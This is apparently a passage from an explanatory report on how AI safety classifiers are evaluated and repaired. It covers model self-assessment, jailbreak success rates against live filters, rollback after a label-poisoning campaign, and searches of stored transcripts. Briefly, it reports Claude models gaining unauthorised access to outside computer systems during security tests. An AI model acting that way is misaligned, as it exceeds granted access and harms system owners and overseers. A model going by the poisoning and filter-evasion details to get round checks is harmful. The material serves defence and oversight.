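Users don't see the assessments, so it is difficult for them to learn how to avoid a flag. When Anthropic tested the method as a live filter, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what it blocked and try again. The company instead groups the flags by customer each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff.

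Self-assessment is less independent than a separate detector because, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, the model is judging a conversation it has just taken part in. A jailbreak that persuaded Claude to answer might also persuade it that the request was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but it wasn't part of the conversation that persuaded Claude.

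The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, not with expert judgments of which conversations were harmful. If the two shared a blind spot, as Kohli's AI judges often did, the figure wouldn't show it. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. If those classifiers were trained on self-assessment verdicts, agreement between the two would be weaker evidence of accuracy, so an operator should keep some human-labelled cases to check both.

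### Rolling back a poisoned version

If harmful requests are getting through, the operator should restore a safe version before investigating every label. Bursztein advises operators to prepare and test a recovery process that includes a way to pause the system and a list of people to call.

Rolling back to the previous version is not always safe, because a slow campaign may have affected several releases. The operator has to find the earliest bad label and return to a version trained before it, which may also undo genuine improvements. If Anthropic had gone back to the cybersecurity classifier that Fable 5 launched with in June 2026, it would have reopened the bypass that Amazon researchers found. An operator could instead run both versions on the affected topic and block any request that either one blocks, though this would produce more false positives.

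A model that follows written rules could also temporarily cover the topic. OpenAI uses an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a safety policy and decides whether content complies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this lets the company update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, though such reasoning takes more computing power and time.

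The operator can then remove the bad labels, using the records of who submitted and approved each correction. In the earlier campaign, reviewers overturned 282 decisions on the attacked topic, 250 of them wrongly. Removing all 282 is quicker than sorting them first, and experts can restore the 32 correct ones later. The operator would also have to delete more than 37,000 synthetic samples if it had generated them at Sangfor's rate of about 133 per correction.

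The operator then has to retrain the classifier. Starting from the last version's parameters would save time but carry some of the poison forward, so the repaired version should start from a model trained before the attack. It also needs the same tests and staged release as any other version, plus more expert-labelled examples on the attacked topic. By then, honest users will be complaining about blocks that the rollback brought back, so the operator may be tempted to skip some of these steps.

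### Reviewing what got through

The operator can't take back answers people have already received, but it can look for the accounts that got them, stop further misuse and warn the authorities if necessary. In the example, two weeks of full service with the poisoned version would let through about eight harmful virology requests, compared with fewer than one normally. To find these requests, the operator can run the restored classifier over the stored traffic and read the requests that it blocks but the poisoned version allowed. This works only if the operator has kept the allowed requests, which conflicts with deleting private conversations quickly.

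Anthropic had to make such a search after contractors used its models without the usual biology filters, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a failure of oversight rather than a poisoning attack. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

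Staff read all 62 transcripts, plus 30 chosen at random from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. An operator making a similar search should also read some transcripts that the model didn't flag, to estimate how many it missed.

A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns a different problem, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth incident in relevant transcripts that the scan had left out.

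Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An operator searching for the effects of a poisoned classifier could likewise check that its search finds the harmful requests that revealed the attack.
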